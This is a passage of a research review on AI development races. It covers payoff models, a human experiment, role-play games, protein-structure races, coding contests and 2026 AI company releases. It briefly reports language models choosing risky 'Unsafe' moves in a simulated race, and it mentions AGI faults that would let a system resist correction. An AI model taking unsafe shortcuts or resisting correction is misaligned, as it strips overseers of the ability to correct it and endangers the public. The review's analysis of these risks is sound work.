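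A race consists of many rounds of development. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves faster. A developer who skips them may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings. Developers follow one of three strategies. They can be always safe, always unsafe, or conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying the opponent's last move. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) adds a conditional strategy that starts unsafe.

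In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income from each round. Let s be the speed of an unsafe developer, with a safe developer's speed set to 1, and let d be the probability that an always-unsafe developer suffers a setback. Two safe developers have even odds of the prize, and so do two unsafe ones. The unsafe pair finishes s times as fast but keeps its winnings only with probability 1 − d. Han and colleagues measure earnings per round, so safety is better for the pair when 1 is greater than s(1 − d), or

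d > 1 − 1/s.

Safety needs a higher d to spread by imitation. Suppose half of a developer's opponents are safe and half are unsafe. A safe developer shares the prize with safe opponents and loses to unsafe ones. An unsafe developer beats the safe opponents and shares the prize with the unsafe ones, so it wins three times as much before counting its speed and its setbacks. Safe strategies therefore spread only when

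d > 1 − 1/(3s).

The table shows the result for s = 1.5.

| Chance of a setback | Better for developers as a group | What spreads | Effect of enforcing safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Delays benefits |
| 33% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Raises developers' average earnings |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Changes little |

With five developers in each race instead of two, the middle range extends from 33% to 94%, because a safe developer is more likely to meet at least one unsafe rival.

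The first row is weak support for leaving an AGI race alone. "Better" here refers only to the developers' average earnings and ignores harm to the public. Measuring earnings per round also treats a race finished in half the time as twice as valuable, which suits products that companies replace every year better than an AGI built once. If only the size of the prize counted, two safe developers would do better than two unsafe ones whatever the risk of a setback. The model's use of imitation also fits AGI poorly, since developers cannot learn from the results of earlier AGI races. Han and colleagues acknowledge that AGI would probably require solutions from several races of different lengths.

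In a long race, the income from each round matters more than the final prize. Suppose the market is worth 4 a round, precautions cost 1, and nobody catches developers who skip them. Two safe developers each earn 1 a round, while two unsafe ones each earn 2 but lose it all with probability d. Safety is better for the pair when d is above 50%, but conditional safety spreads once d is above 25%, because an unsafe developer can exploit a conditional one for only one round. Han and colleagues conclude that when d is between 25% and 50%, developers are too cautious and governments should encourage them to take risks.

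This conclusion seems to come from a quirk in the payoffs. A conditionally safe developer that meets an unsafe one skips precautions in every round after the first, but the equations never give it a setback, even though the text says that the risk should grow with every unsafe round. If the conditional developer faced the same risk as its opponent, its strategy would spread only when d was above 50%, and the range in which developers are too cautious would disappear.

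The contrast between short and long races is better supported, because a conditional strategy can punish an unsafe rival only if enough rounds remain, and in a short race the unsafe developer wins before that can happen. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts (2022) wrote for general readers that one rule for every AI race would work badly, and that the races due to end soonest would be the most important to regulate.

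### Does a greater shared danger restrain the racers?

A greater danger makes a team more likely to wait if waiting would make the team itself safer. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't make a team safer, because its rival is certain to release an equally dangerous AGI. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a leader that slows down reduces the danger directly, and a rival that can see the slowdown may slow down too. In Han and colleagues' model, an unsafe developer brings the setback on itself, so safe strategies are more likely to spread when the risk of a setback is higher. The companies in Gan's model also slow down when the danger is greater, although each considers only its own share of the harm.

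Han and colleagues tested the effect of spreading the danger rather than increasing it, using a version in which an unsafe developer's setback also destroys some or all of its safe opponent's earnings. In short races this made little difference, because the safe developer had already lost the prize. In long races it led to more unsafe behaviour, because precautions no longer protected the developers who took them. With the numbers above, the risk at which conditional safety spreads rises from 25% to 50% when the safe opponent loses everything.

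Tan's argument therefore holds for a team that cannot influence its rival, but this assumption does not follow from the danger being shared. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms share the danger completely and can still hold back, as long as each can observe and respond to the other's actions. A developer in a real race is probably somewhere between these cases. It can see a rival's products but not its unreleased systems, and it has to guess whether a pause would change the rival's plans.

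Even a team that can influence its rival may stop responding to added danger if the danger becomes extreme. In the example with two equally advanced firms above the safety line, the longest wait they will accept rises from 2.3 years at a danger of 8% a year to about 5.6 years at 30%. It then falls to about 4.1 years at 100%, because the firms no longer expect to survive the wait.

Fudenberg and Koh find a stronger version of this effect when the danger continues after everyone has stopped, so that stopping prevents only further increases in danger. Suppose progress raises a firm's profit by 10% a year, the firm discounts the future at 3% a year, and each year of progress adds one percentage point to the yearly risk of disaster. If the risk is already 5% a year, the added risk lowers the value of the firm's future profits at a rate of 12.5% a year, which is more than the 10% gain, so the firm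 stops. If the risk is already 10% a year, the same increase lowers that value at a rate of only 7.7% a year, so the firm keeps going.

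## Experiments with people in a simulated race

In most of these models, the teams calculate their best reply, and in Han and colleagues' model, the developers copy whatever has earned the most. Real people may do neither. Fernández Domingos and Han turned the imitation model into a game and paid 338 people to play it online.

### How the game worked

Each participant ran an imaginary company and faced one anonymous rival for at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so nobody knew which round would be the last.

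In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round, 2.4 against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one, compared with 1 and 0.6 for Safe. The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

A player's risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who suffered a setback lost everything they had earned in the race. Only a winner or a tied player could suffer one, so a loser kept the earnings from each round however often they had chosen Unsafe.

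Two players who always chose Safe could each expect 59 points. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 61 points if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 at 60% and 7 at 90%. Once the maximum risk passed about 13%, both players could therefore expect more points if they both always chose Safe than if they both always chose Unsafe.

Players still had a strong incentive to choose Unsafe once. In a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe move was enough to win the whole prize. When the maximum setback risk was 60%, that one move carried a risk of only 6.7%, so the player could expect about 103 points.

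### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They predicted fewer Unsafe choices at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also predicted that a player's general taste for risk would affect how often that player chose Unsafe.

Neither prediction held. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels. The experimenters had measured each player's taste for risk by asking them to pick one of six coin-flip gambles, which ranged from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. That choice did not predict how often the player chose Unsafe in the race.

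The study was too small to rule out a difference of a few percentage points between the two risk levels. The rules may also have made the difference in risk hard for players to notice. In a nine-round race, raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% means that each Unsafe choice adds 10 percentage points of risk instead of 6.7, and a player needs only one more Unsafe choice than the rival to win.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing these results. In a simple comparison, its players chose Unsafe significantly more often (64% of the time) than players in the other two groups. (A figure caption in the paper mistakenly reverses this result.) But the three groups played in different months, and their makeup differed. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. The difference was no longer significant in regressions that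 adjusted for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

Players took large risks. When the maximum risk was 90%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in 56% of rounds had a 50% chance of losing everything.

### How players responded to their rivals

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices that players made from the second round on. Patterns found this way are weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because a researcher who looks for many patterns will find some by chance.

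Players tended to follow their rivals, and this was the clearest pattern. Among players who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds of choosing Unsafe in the next round by 83% and 90% in the two most detailed regressions (coefficients of 0.607 and 0.640). For such a player, this would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

The effect was smaller in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair of players its own baseline. In that regression, a rival's Unsafe move raised the odds by about a third (a coefficient of 0.282), and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057). The baseline removes any tendency for both members of a pair to take more risks than other pairs throughout the race. Because the experiment matched players at random, that shared tendency may have come from their responses to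 each other, in which case the smaller figure understates the effect.

The evidence that falling behind leads players to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by 26% in one regression (p = 0.048) and by 21% in another (p = 0.113). But if the leader had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the first regression implies that each step ahead raised the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about 19%. In simpler regressions that ignore these combinations of previous choices, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though the effect was not clearly different from zero.

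The effect of a player's position is hard to measure in this game because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe. The leaders therefore include more players who take risks anyway, which could hide an effect of falling behind. The more detailed regression partly corrects for this by including each player's first move. Players who began with Unsafe were somewhat more likely to choose it later.

### The four-strategy model

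Fernández Domingos and Han then built a model with the three strategies of Han and colleagues (always Safe, always Unsafe, and a copier of the rival's last move that starts with Safe) and a second copier that starts with Unsafe. In a simulated population, a player who uses strategy B switches to strategy A with probability

1/(1 + exp(−β(f_A − f_B))),

where f_A and f_B are the average earnings of the two strategies. The number β measures how strongly earnings guide imitation. Players also switch at random now and then.

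Always playing Safe is never an equilibrium in this model, because a rival can win with one Unsafe move at the start. At a maximum risk of 10%, the strategy that always plays Unsafe spreads. At 60%, the most common strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival. Two players who both do this keep playing Unsafe, so almost every move is still Unsafe.

At 90%, the copier that starts with Safe takes over. Against an Unsafe rival, it stays half a step behind, collects its earnings from each round and never faces a setback, so losing on purpose is better than winning. This is a peculiarity of the game's rules. Losing a real race would not protect a developer from a catastrophe that a rival caused.

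The table compares the players' choices with the model's predictions when earnings strongly guide imitation (β = 2). The predictions come from *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study whose authors include Fernández Domingos and Han.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices predicted | Unsafe choices by players |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
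| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model fits much better when β is 0.01 and random switching is more common. At that value, players adopt a strategy that earns 50 points more than their own only 62% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The better fit is weak support for the model. If all four strategies were equally common, exactly half of all moves would be Unsafe at any level of risk, so adding enough randomness brings the predictions close to the players' actual rates of 56% to 64%, whether or not people use these strategies.

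### Whether competition caused the risk-taking

Every player in the experiment had a rival, so the results cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition. The unsafe option earned more in every round, and a person playing alone might have chosen it for that reason. Measuring the effect of competition would require a second group that faced the same choices without a rival.

Also, a setback in the experiment hurt only the player who had taken the risks, whereas people worry that one AGI developer's haste could harm everyone. People might be more careful if their choices could ruin somebody else, or less careful if they bore only part of the harm. The experiment did not test either possibility.

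The link between a rival's move and a player's next choice also does not prove that one caused the other, because both depend on everything that has happened in the race so far. An experiment could settle this by having a computer play the rival and choose some of its moves at random.

An older experiment on investment did include people without rivals. In *Myopic risk-taking in tournaments*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) gave 280 Norwegian students 100 points per round for nine rounds and let them bet any of those points on a lottery. A bet paid two and a half times the stake with probability one-third and lost the stake otherwise. Some students kept what they earned. The others competed in groups of three, and only the student with the most points in each group at the end won a prize.

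Half of the students in each condition bet and saw the results every round. The rest fixed their bets for three rounds at a time and saw the results after each block. The table gives the average bet.

| Timing of bets and results | No rivals | Tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 49 | 60 |
| Every three rounds | 59 | 55 |

Competition made students take more risk when they could see the results every round. When they saw the results less often, competition seems to have reduced their risk-taking, though this difference was clear only in the first six rounds. Eriksen and Kvaløy suggest that people dislike trailing and avoid a large bet that could leave them far behind for three rounds. If the same is true of AI developers, the effect of a race may depend on how often they can compare themselves with their rivals.

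This is better evidence that competition can cause risk-taking, but the risk was different. The lottery had a positive average return and could not harm anyone else, so a larger bet was often sensible.

### Why a follower might gamble

In the tournament with results every round, students who were behind bet 68 points on average, while leaders bet 47. This pattern is much clearer than the one in the AI race game. Trailing players in a tournament have little reason to be careful, since second place pays no more than last.

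In *Risk-taking tournaments*, Nieken and Sliwka (2010) studied two contestants who each chose a safe or a risky strategy. They showed that a leader's best choice depends on the size of the lead and on whether the two risky strategies tend to succeed or fail together. People in their laboratory mostly behaved as the theory predicted. A leader can stay ahead by copying the follower's gamble if both gambles always have the same result. But if the results are independent, the leader's gamble could fail while the follower's succeeds, so the leader may prefer to play safe. Two AI developers that take the same shortcut may be closer to the first case, which would give the leader less reason for caution.

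Experiments on patent races measure spending instead of risk, and followers behave differently in them. Zizzo (2002) tested a theory of multi-stage patent races in *Racing with uncertainty* and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were only a little behind, and the race did not turn into a monopoly as the gap widened. In a more recent experiment, *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tied players invested the most and followers the least.

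Followers may both gamble more and invest less because they are unlikely to win. Investment costs money whether or not a player wins, so a follower can save by giving up. Gambling risks much less for a follower, who would probably lose anyway. In the AI race game, choosing Unsafe even paid extra in every round, and a follower who chose it and still lost could not suffer a setback. A real developer that fell behind might likewise find it cheaper to drop precautions than to buy more computing power, although it could also leave the race. None of these experiments let players choose both their spending and their precautions.

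### Role-playing exercises

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game about the future of AI, includes governments, negotiations and espionage, which laboratory games leave out. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes what three organisers saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024.

Four teams usually play two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Microsoft and Tencent. In each turn, a team divides its research effort and takes up to two other actions, such as recruiting scientists, proposing a treaty or hacking a rival. These actions can be secret. The teams work towards AI that would transform society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys such a system, the organiser usually rolls dice to decide whether it is safe, taking account of earlier safety research.

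The organisers gave teams an explicit chance to delay deployment over safety concerns in almost every game, and no team took it. Companies that were close to success often left safety research until the last moment. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, at least one usually broke the agreement in secret. Runners-up sometimes attacked the leader to stop it from finishing.

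Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that teams that paused development before reaching the most advanced systems often avoided a catastrophe. Stopping early may therefore be easier than holding back a finished system when a team is close to winning and fears that a rival is about to deploy.

The absence of any delay is striking because many players worked on AI risk or were training to do so. But they were playing the heads of companies and governments, and may have raced because they thought such leaders would. If so, the result shows how the players expect AI companies to behave, rather than how the companies would behave. A game also lasts only a few hours, and a team that waits on the last turn has no later turn in which to benefit from waiting.

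The organisers influenced the results too. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early, and they judged the outcome of many actions during play. They also wrote the study, partly from memory, since they had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The study had no comparison group that played without competition.

Role-play can still reveal problems that a simple model omits. For example, a treaty to slow down may fail because one side steals the other's research, even if neither side had planned to race. The games show how this could happen and let officials practise their response. But how often it happens in the games depends on the players, the rules and the organisers' judgments, so the games cannot show how likely it is in reality.

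### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven language models play the game of Safe and Unsafe moves, each against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. Google's three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, was closest to the human average of 56%.

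The models also responded differently to risk. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 12% to 15% of the time at every maximum risk, while Gemini 3 Flash went from 100% at the lowest maximum to 54% at the highest. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, as two players would if they wanted to maximise their joint earnings. Two copies of the same model may do this more easily than two strangers, because each is likely to reason as the other does.

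Small changes to a model's instructions could affect its choices more than the rules of the race did. Telling a model that the head of its company loved risk, rather than avoided it, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points in the models given these instructions. People's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model that was not one of the seven, Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules but only 22% of questions about how a move would change the state of the race. The seven may have understood more. Results from models are a poor substitute for evidence about people, but they could become directly relevant if companies let AI systems make decisions about development.

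The same study ran races with three, four and five players, which the human experiment did not. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model chose Unsafe steadily more often as players were added. But each combination of model, risk level and number of players had only ten races, and adding players also changed the payment for each move, so these figures are not enough to show whether a race with more players is more dangerous.

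## Speed and quality in other innovation contests

In the laboratory race game, a random draw decided whether haste hurt a player, but in a real research race, haste can make the work itself worse. Economists can sometimes measure the damage, as Hill and Stein (2025) did in *Race to the Bottom* for structural biologists, who compete to be the first to publish a protein's shape.

### The race to publish protein structures

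A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists need to know the shape to understand how the protein works or to design a drug that binds to it. To find it, they usually grow a crystal of the protein, expose it to X-rays, and build a model of the atoms that fits the X-ray data. They can get sharper data by spending more time on the crystal and a better fit by spending more time on the model, so they have to decide when the work is good enough.

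Teams deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. Hill and Stein analysed 20,434 structures from 1993 to 2018, each the first released for its protein. To measure how promising a project looked beforehand, they predicted how often other papers would cite the structure in its first three years. They used only facts a biologist would have had in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from, and the number of papers already discussing it.

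Hill and Stein could not count the teams working on each protein, so they recorded a race whenever a second team deposited its own structure before the first team's became public. They measured completion time from the day a team X-rayed its crystal to the day it deposited the structure. This leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest step.

Their measure of quality combined the sharpness of the X-ray data, the model's fit to the tenth of the data that the biologist had set aside, and the share of amino acids at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks all three, so a team cannot exaggerate the quality of its work. The measure reflects accuracy regardless of the protein's importance, which makes it a better stand-in for safety than the performance that most prizes reward.

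### Why fear of a rival shortens the work

*Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2017) models the decision these biologists face. Each researcher has a breakthrough in private and then chooses how long to develop the idea before publishing it. Waiting improves the idea but gives an unseen rival time to publish first.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose that after m years of work an idea has reached a fraction 1 − e^(−m) of its full quality, which is 63% after one year and 86% after two. The researcher discounts the future at 5% a year and gets nothing if a rival publishes first, which happens at a rate of λ per year. Publishing after m years is then worth

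e^(−(0.05 + λ)m) · (1 − e^(−m)),

and the researcher does best to stop when quality reaches 1/(1.05 + λ). Without a rival, that is 95%, after about three years of work. If λ is 0.45, which means a 36% chance that a rival publishes in any given year, the researcher stops at 67%, after only 13 months.

In the full model, both researchers choose how long to wait, so the threat each one faces depends on the other's choice. Bobtcheff and colleagues found that improving researchers' ability to discover ideas and improving their ability to develop them have contrasting effects on quality. The example suggests why. If easier discovery doubles λ to 0.9, quality falls from 67% to 51%. If researchers instead develop ideas twice as fast and λ stays at 0.45, quality rises to 80%, although they stop sooner. AI tools that speed up both the search for new capabilities and the testing of new systems could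 therefore raise or lower the quality of an AGI.

Hill and Stein add the decision to enter the race. In their model, a project's importance multiplies the whole payoff, so it does not directly change how long a scientist should wait. But an important project attracts more teams, and competition from those teams shortens the wait. The most important proteins should therefore get the most hurried work.

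Secrecy can also slow a race down. In Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti's *Negative Results in Science*, two players privately gather evidence about whether a risky project is worth pursuing. A player who is about to go first has to consider that the rival may be holding back because it found a problem. Both players therefore wait for stronger evidence than they would if all results were public. An AI developer might likewise hesitate if a capable rival had not released a similar system and the developer suspected that the reason was a danger rather than a delay.

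### Whether the race caused the lower quality

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of their promise scale with proteins at the 10th. About 10% of the more promising proteins were in a recorded race, compared with 6% of the others. Teams finished the more promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took 1.8 years, and the quality of their work was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

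Any extra difficulty in solving promising proteins seems to explain little of the quality gap, because adjusting for the size of the structure reduced it by only a tenth. When Hill and Stein compared projects run by the same lead scientist, the gap was still about half a standard deviation, so most of it cannot be due to careless scientists choosing promising proteins.

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many kinds of protein as possible, provide a better check. They publish papers on 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other teams, so they lose less if another team finishes first. If quality fell only because promising proteins are harder to map, it should fall equally for both kinds of team. Between the least and the most promising proteins, it fell by about 0.26 standard deviations for structural-genomics groups and about 0.65 for other teams.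 Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition.

They consider this a cautious estimate, because the structural-genomics groups may care a little about being first too. But these groups also have larger teams and tend to work on smaller proteins. They finish more than a year sooner on average, partly because they often write no paper, yet their structures are at least as good. A team can finish early without working less carefully if it saves the time elsewhere.

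The most direct comparison, between teams in recorded races and other teams, gives a weaker result. The racing teams finished about five months sooner, but their structures were practically the same quality. Hill and Stein argue that a recorded race is a poor measure of what a team feared while it was working, since a team can worry about a rival that does not exist or overlook one that does. Their survey supports this. Structural biologists put the chance of a rival at 57% even for a project of moderate importance, but only 8% of the structures outside the genomics groups were in a recorded race.

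To get around the problem, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other species, because teams race more often to solve human ones. The structures of human proteins were about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality, and teams finished them about two months sooner. This is evidence about competition only if human proteins are not harder to solve for some other reason. By the available measures of size, they are slightly simpler, if anything.

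In an experiment within the survey, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some, at random, that a rival was very likely and others that a rival was very unlikely. Those told a rival was very likely expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those told it was very unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list that included repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, the threat of a rival shortened the planned time in every field and reduced the planned checks in nearly all.

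Random assignment rules out the explanation that competitive projects are just harder. But the biologists were answering about imaginary projects, and only about a tenth of those who received the survey completed it. The drop in checks is also small compared with the one-third cut in time. Either most of the time saved came from something other than checking, or the biologists planned to do the same checks less thoroughly, which would not show up in the list of checks.

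These results suggest that racing can lower quality even when the winner does not take everything. Hill and Stein's *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) found that the losers of such races received only 21% fewer citations than the winners, though that gap may matter a great deal to a young scientist looking for a job. An AGI race may therefore be dangerous even if the winner's advantage is smaller than winner-takes-all models assume.

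### The cost of repairing rushed work

Designing a drug around a protein requires an accurate structure. About 35% of the structures from teams outside the genomics groups were too blurred for this by one common standard. Other biologists later improved many of the poor structures, which closed about three-quarters of the quality gap that Hill and Stein attribute to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average to appear, and the best version took 4.1.

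The repairs took a lot of work because a better structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment. Suppose a good structure takes a year to produce, and a hurried team produces a poor one in six months. Another team that wants the good version still has to spend the full year, so together they spend eighteen months on twelve months' work. Other kinds of research are easier to extend. When the ornithologist Charles Sibley surveyed egg proteins from more than 700 bird species, he could have published half the survey early, and somebody else could have added the remaining species without repeating his work.

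Hill and Stein estimate that redoing rushed work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since the archive opened in 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure. Other assumptions about the cost per structure widen the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. The high figures count every repeated structure, whether or not it was an improvement. Even the low figures are calculated as if racing caused every improvement they include, although biologists would probably have redone some of these proteins anyway as their equipment got better. Hill and Stein offer the figures only as an order of magnitude, and they do not claim that science would be better off with less competition overall, since rivalry may also make scientists work harder.

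Early structural biologists avoided much of this waste through a custom. Once a team announced that it had crystallised a protein, others usually let that team finish the work alone. Growing the crystal depends heavily on luck, so success is more likely when several teams try. Building the model is more predictable, and a second team adds little except pressure. The custom broke down as the field grew and unsolved proteins became scarcer.

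### When more contestants improve the best result

A contest for the best entry can benefit from extra contestants, just as the search for a crystal can. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder, a platform on which programmers compete to solve problems. In each event, TopCoder divided hundreds of entrants into groups of up to 20 and gave every group the same three problems and 75 minutes to solve them. The study counts each group's work on each problem as one contest, for a total of 9,661.

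Nearly all the groups had between 15 and 20 members, and their sizes varied partly because some people signed up but did not appear. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare groups of different sizes working on the same problem, after adjusting for the programmers' past ratings.

Each extra rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, so going from 15 programmers to 20 would lower it by 23 points, or 8% of the average. The best score in the group did not measurably change. Boudreau and colleagues argue that programmers try less hard when more rivals make them less likely to win, but that more attempts make an excellent one more likely. They inferred the loss of effort from the scores because they could not observe it directly.

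The balance between the two effects depended on the problem. About half the problems belonged to a single field, such as geometry, and could be solved by a fairly standard method. One asked how many playing cards could form a bridge of a given length, and 82% of the submitted answers were correct. The others combined several fields, so it was less clear how to begin. Of the 338 programmers who opened a problem about basketball strategy, only 47 solved it.

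| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in best score per extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| One field | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields | −2.3 | +2.2 |

Whether more competitors improve the best result can depend on how uncertain the problem is. Suppose each attempt at a routine problem earns a random score between 45 and 55. The best of five attempts averages 53.3, and the best of ten averages 54.1. If scores on an uncertain problem range from 0 to 100, the best of five averages 83.3 and the best of ten averages 90.9. Now suppose five more rivals discourage everyone enough to lower each score by 3 points. The best result then falls by about 2 points on the routine problem but rises by almost 5 on the uncertain one.

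Extra attempts may not be the only reason the best scores held up. Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, argued that every contestant tries less hard as more people enter. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrected their theory and showed that some experts may try harder, because their best rival is stronger in a larger field. Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti, in *Performance Responses To Competition Across Skill-Levels In Rank Order Tournaments*, found this pattern in practice, with most contestants doing worse against more rivals but the most skilled doing better.

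The leading AI developers are probably more like the experts than like the typical programmer. But a comparison of 15 programmers with 20 provides little evidence about whether five AI developers would behave differently from two.

### Prizes for the first and prizes for the best

More attempts improve the outcome of a software contest because somebody compares the entries before choosing a winner. A race to be first ends before anybody can compare them. The next table shows how this affects the winner's average quality when each attempt has a random quality between 0 and 100.

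| Attempts | Best wins | First wins, speed unrelated to quality | First wins, faster work always worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67 | 50 | 33 |
| 5 | 83 | 50 | 17 |
| 10 | 91 | 50 | 9 |

In this table, no team changes its behaviour because of its rivals. A prize for finishing first lowers quality in the last column because it selects the most hurried attempt, and that attempt gets worse as teams are added. If teams also hurry more when they have more rivals, as the biologists seem to, quality would fall further.

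TopCoder's rules combine the two kinds of prize. Programmers lose points as time passes, but a program that fails the tests scores nothing. Even so, the share of submissions not marked wrong fell by about 0.4 percentage points with each added rival, though this estimate is less certain than the effect on scores. *A comparison of races and tournaments in the field*, by Blasco, Boudreau and colleagues, compares a race, a contest for the best entry, and a contest for the best entry with a minimum standard of quality. It points out that a race can be cheaper because it may avoid having too many people take part.

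An AGI contest might reward both speed and quality. Customers can compare AI systems before they buy, so they reward the system that is best in the ways they can judge. If the first AGI gave its developer a lasting lead, the contest would be closer to a race. Neither kind of prize rewards safety unless somebody can test for it before the winner receives the prize.

Bad entries are also harmless in a programming contest, because nobody has to use them. But if several developers deploy their AGIs, the least safe one may matter most, as in Polborn's model. If the attempts are independent, having more of them could make the best AGI safer and the worst one more dangerous.

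### Errors that are harder to repair

Hill and Stein cite one case in which time pressure may have caused an error in a safety-critical field. During AstraZeneca's trial of its Covid-19 vaccine, some participants accidentally received half a dose. Scientists said the mistake had weakened their confidence in the results, and correcting it would have meant recruiting new participants and starting again. It is unclear how much rivalry contributed, since the pandemic alone gave the company a reason to hurry.

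A poor protein structure mostly wastes other researchers' time and money, and they can replace it within a few years. The safety claim is about faults that would let an AGI cause a catastrophe or resist correction, which no later team could fix. The three-quarters of lost quality that biologists eventually recovered is therefore a poor guide to how much safety people could recover after rushing to build an AGI.

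Biologists can also see which structures need more work, because the archive scores every structure by the same rules. AGI has no agreed safety score. A developer might not discover that it had tested too little until its system failed, and a rival that had copied the shortcut would have no earlier warning.

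## What the conduct of AI companies shows

Nobody scores how careful AI companies are, as a public archive does for the quality of protein structures, so the evidence has to come from what the companies release, promise, delay and get wrong. This evidence bears on the safety argument's claims that competition makes developers cut precautions and that precautions slow them down.

### The race in late 2026

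The leading developers release new models every few weeks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9 (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks, on November 18. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, ranked Neon third on its index, behind Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, November 2026). Another Google model had ranked first three weeks earlier.

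Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The sums at stake are large. By the writer Benjamin Todd's count in *AI wasn't overhyped* (October 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized revenue by July. In November, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*).

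Research also seems to be speeding up. In November, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, analysed the figures. The analysis covered 13 models, which OpenAI had tested on its own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and seven times as fast after February 2026, by about 0.156 a year.

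The figure covers one company and one measure. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, much of the sudden drop was OpenAI catching up with its own earlier plans. Two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis METR suggested on December 5, that models may differ in how well they use additional output.

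A separate METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when the team includes other companies' models.

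Even a real acceleration would not show that companies take less care. The METR team tentatively attributes about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to help from AI, and a company without rivals could use the same tools. But when research is faster, a company loses more progress by waiting. At twice the old pace, a six-week delay loses as much progress as a twelve-week delay did before.

### Shortened tests and late documents

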